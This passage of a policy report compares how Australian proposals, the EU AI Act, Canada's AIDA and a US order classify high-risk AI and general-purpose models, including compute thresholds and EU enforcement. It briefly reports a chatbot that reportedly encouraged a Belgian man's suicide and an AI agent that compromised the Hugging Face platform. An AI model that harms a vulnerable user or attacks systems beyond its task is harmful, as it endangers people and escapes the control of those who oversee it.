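The EU's experience since 2024 suggests that a list still leaves much to interpret. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 (*High-risk AI system guidance published*, 2026), but it released drafts on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the part on Annex III discusses examples of systems that are high-risk, systems that are not, and systems that would be high-risk but qualify for an exemption.

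The European Commission says these examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them. The EU started with a list and then needed examples to explain it, which brings its approach fairly close to the committee's combination. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* that the guidelines are not binding, although national authorities are expected to follow them, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

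Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* explains that whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the provider sets out. This gives some support to the Human Technology Institute's worry about misdescription. The act partly addresses the problem by making a business that repurposes a system for a high-risk use take on the provider's duties. Most of the high-risk duties have been delayed, so no enforcement record yet shows how well this works.

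### Three systems compared

The department concluded that software judging job applicants' suitability would be high-risk under its principles, because it can affect access to work and discriminate against groups. The developer and the employer would have to reach that conclusion themselves. The EU legislature has already made the decision for them by naming software that filters applications or evaluates candidates in Annex III. The vendor of a tool that ranks applicants might claim an exemption because the tool is only preparatory and a recruiter makes the final choice, but ranking people on their personal data is normally profiling, which rules out the exemption. The Canadian schedule also covered recruitment. Under Recommendation 2, the principles would apply and any sensible list would name this use, so the choice of method matters little here, except that a list gives the answer sooner.

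The department gave the example of a system that pre-fills payroll data from existing time and attendance records, which it considered unlikely to be high-risk. Under the principles, the employer and developer would make that judgement. In the EU, the system probably falls outside the employment uses in Annex III, and if it fell within them, the provider could claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The Canadian text is harder to apply because it covered matters relating to employment decisions, including pay, with no general exemption for routine tasks. The answer would depend on whether copying hours into a form helps to determine someone's pay. The result under Recommendation 2 would be the same as under the principles unless the list included a broad workplace entry. Under Recommendation 5, a union could argue that a payroll error affects workers' rights.

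A companion chatbot that exchanges text messages with lonely 14-year-olds and encourages them to treat it as a friend would plausibly be high-risk under the principles because of the danger to mental health. This example is hypothetical, and neither the department nor the committee classified such a system. The proposals paper mentions a Belgian man who reportedly took his own life in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to. But the developer would make the first assessment, and might decide that its filters reduce the risk enough. Leaver's *Response to the 'Proposals Paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI'* argued that the proposals needed specific language on how children's experience of AI may differ. Such language would make it harder for a developer to assess the chatbot as if its users were adults.

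Annex III has no entry for companion chatbots. Its emotion recognition entry covers systems that infer feelings from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so it would not cover a chatbot that guesses a teenager's mood from typed messages. A voice version might qualify, and a chatbot inside a toy could be high-risk under the act's separate rules on products. The provider of a text version must still make clear that the chatbot is a machine, and the act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability in ways that cause significant harm. But the Commission could not simply add companion chatbots to the list, because they don't fit any of its eight areas. Canada's schedule also had no class for them.

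The committee worried about this kind of omission, and its combination of principles and a list would handle the case better than either foreign list. The principles could cover the chatbot immediately, and the government could add it to the list later. Until then, the company selling the chatbot would decide whether it was high-risk.

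## Whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk

A company that sells a companion chatbot usually rents or downloads the language model behind it from another firm. The same model may also help people write software, summarise medical notes or screen job applicants. A definition of high-risk AI based on uses can cover the chatbot and the screening tool, but it leaves open what the firm that built the model must do. Recommendation 3 of the majority report was to add general-purpose models themselves to the list of high-risk uses.

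### Models without a fixed use

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed two categories of high-risk AI. The six principles apply to the first, which covers AI with known or foreseeable uses. The second covers general-purpose models, because their developers cannot foresee every use or test a model in every setting where a customer might put it. The department warned that by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

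The proposals paper is inconsistent about which models belong in this category. The department first limited it to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but eleven pages later it proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models. It also asked the public whether the guardrails should apply to all of these models and how to identify the high-risk ones. Its suggestions for identifying them included the six principles, the amount of computation used in training, and advice from a scientific panel.

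### The Canadian, EU and American designs

Canada's amended AIDA would have required developers of every general-purpose model to manage their data, assess foreseeable harms, test whether their safeguards worked, provide for human oversight and describe the system in plain language. The department took this to mean that Canada regarded all such models as inherently high-risk. But Canada's schedule of high-impact uses did not list them, and the developers' duties were in separate provisions.

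The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider (the act's term for a developer) must document its models for regulators and for businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Such harms include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

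The act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if training it took more than 10^25 operations (individual computer calculations). This threshold is a shortcut for identifying "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this tier. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model with such capabilities must also pose a systemic risk, as the act defines it, to belong there.

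Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Recommendation 3 is closest to the Canadian design because it has no threshold. It is further from the EU design, under which a model is not high-risk just because it is general-purpose.

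### The majority's reasons

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence cited no foreign law when it explained Recommendation 3 (paragraphs 2.175 to 2.177). It argued mainly from the conduct of the large technology companies. It complained that their models are opaque and that the companies already have massive market power, avoid accountability, take copyrighted works and personal information without consent, and avoided the committee's questions. It also mentioned the breadth and scale of the models' possible applications.

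The committee had good evidence of evasion:

- Amazon confirmed that it had used a "limited number" of recordings from Alexa, its home voice assistant, to improve the service. It answered most of the follow-up questions by pointing to its terms of use and privacy policy. Asked whether it trained models on content from Kindle, Audible or Prime Video, it replied that it did not disclose specific sources.
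- Google received a list of 28 of its products and a question about which ones had supplied user data for training. It replied that it trained only on publicly available data. Read literally, this rules out private emails, but it leaves open what Google takes from public pages on its own services.
- Meta confirmed that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. It did not answer whether it had used private messages, or photos of children that adults had posted.

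The committee also cited the May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores models on 100 indicators. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

This is a strong case for compulsory disclosure. Firms that won't tell senators where their data comes from are unlikely to tell customers voluntarily, and the guardrails on data and record-keeping would give a regulator records to inspect. The guardrails would address some of the other complaints less well. They would not reduce any company's market power, which is a matter for competition law, or decide whether training on a novel infringes copyright. Secrecy also doesn't show that a model is high-risk, since a company can be secretive about a fairly harmless one.

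The committee made little use of its best argument, that a single model can do harm in many settings at once. Earlier in the same chapter, it had warned that the most advanced models might help people design chemical weapons. That risk is a reason to regulate a model however its developer behaves, but the committee didn't mention it in the three paragraphs on Recommendation 3.

### Objections and replies

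The committee gave the companies' objections half a sentence, mentioning only their complaint that compliance would be burdensome. It replied that firms with the resources to develop these models have the resources to comply. That is true of Amazon, Google and Meta, but the recommendation has no exception for smaller developers. The department's definition of a developer also includes anyone who adapts a model, which can cost very little. A small Australian firm that customised a free model for accountants could therefore have been responsible for a high-risk model. The department had at least asked how much a business should be able to adapt a model before counting as a developer.

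Another objection is that a model is not a "use", so it does not belong on a list of uses. Parliament could solve the drafting problem by giving models their own part of the act, as the EU did. But several guardrails would still be hard to apply to models because they depend on how the AI is used, such as the duties to tell people that AI is making a decision about them and to let them challenge the result. An employer using a hiring tool can do both, but the company that trained the underlying model doesn't know who the applicants are. The department anticipated this problem and asked how it could adapt the guardrails for different models.

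The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) criticised the definition of a general-purpose model. The department had proposed to cover any model "capable of being adapted for use, for a variety of purposes". It distinguished these models from narrow AI, which people would have to redesign to use on a broader range of problems. The bank could not see a clear line between adapting and redesigning. It gave the example of a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) that classifies flowers. If someone reworked it to classify trees, it might count as general-purpose. The committee did not define the term, so under Recommendation 3 a model's high-risk status would have depended on this unclear distinction.

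Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds' argument that robust principles make a list redundant would apply to general-purpose models too, but it is weaker here than for hiring software. The department wrote its principles to assess whether a system is high-risk "due to its use", so a developer applying them to a model would have to predict its uses, which is the original difficulty. The senators' argument would be stronger if Parliament added a principle about a model's capabilities.

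Some harms have no obvious place on a list of uses. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes an AI agent, running on two OpenAI models, that compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Neither the EU list nor the Canadian one has an entry for this. The incident supports imposing special duties on developers of highly capable models, though not on every developer of a general-purpose model.

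### Two models from 2024

A common estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Two models that Meta released in 2024 show how much the designs differ. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7 × 10^23, operations. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or about 50 times as many.

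| Regime | Llama 3 8B (2024) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 3 | All the guardrails | All the guardrails |
| Canada's amended AIDA | All the general-purpose duties | The same duties |
| EU AI Act | Baseline duties | Baseline and systemic-risk duties |
| US order of 2023 | No report | No report |

The smaller model used about one-fourteenth of the training compute that marks the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It still counts as general-purpose, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally include language models that took more than 10^23 operations to train. The Reserve Bank's flower classifier would fall far below that. The EU act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

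The larger model is at nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the US one, so the US order would not have required a report on one of the most capable open models of its year. Recommendation 3 and the Canadian bill would have treated the two models alike.

Adapting a model can take far less compute than building it. By the same formula, training the smaller model on another 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/150,000 of what Meta used to build it. The Commission's guidelines account for this by generally treating a business that modifies a model as a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original compute. An Australian act would have needed a similar rule.

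### The EU rules since August 2025

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that they became enforceable for new models a year later and will become enforceable for existing models, such as the two Llamas, in 2027.

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the act by following it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says enforcement for these companies will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign have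 the same legal duties but must prove compliance in another way.

By September 2026 the European code had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Of the three companies that frustrated the Senate committee, two accepted the code and Meta refused. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

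Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, could only engage with companies informally for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

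The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), says providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, and the Commission did not name the companies. The Senate committee wanted this kind of compulsory disclosure, though the public may never see the answers.

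It is too early to tell whether the rules make models safer, and the meaning of parts of the code is still unsettled. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk.

The EU's experience does suggest two advantages of separating models from high-risk uses, the first of which is timing. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for models became enforceable even though most of the high-risk rules were delayed. If models had been on the high-risk list, the delay would probably have covered them too.

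The other advantage is that a regulator can concentrate on a few companies. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a policy organisation, urged the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. An Australian regulator would probably be smaller still, and the one Albanese announced has a similarly narrow focus.

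### Criticism of compute thresholds

Any law with a tier for the most capable models has to define which models belong in it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends training compute as a practical but indirect measure of risk, because regulators can quantify it and act early. It warns that developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less compute, so any fixed threshold will go out of date. It also notes that the European Commission can change the EU threshold without the European Parliament's full approval.

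A fixed compute threshold can also become too low. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute used for the leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in two years, and a threshold that once caught only those models will also catch many models well behind the leaders. The paper also objects that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

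*Beyond Training* (2026) criticises the thresholds for ignoring the compute a model uses when it runs. A developer can often get better answers from a model by running it longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

The EU's power to designate models below the threshold partly solves this problem. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use it for ESM3, a model for designing proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, which is a tenth of the EU threshold but above the lower American threshold for biological models. Designation depends on officials noticing such a model and understanding what it can do. Recommendation 3 would have avoided the need for a threshold, but it would also have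 given Llama 3 8B the same label as a model that might help someone design a weapon.
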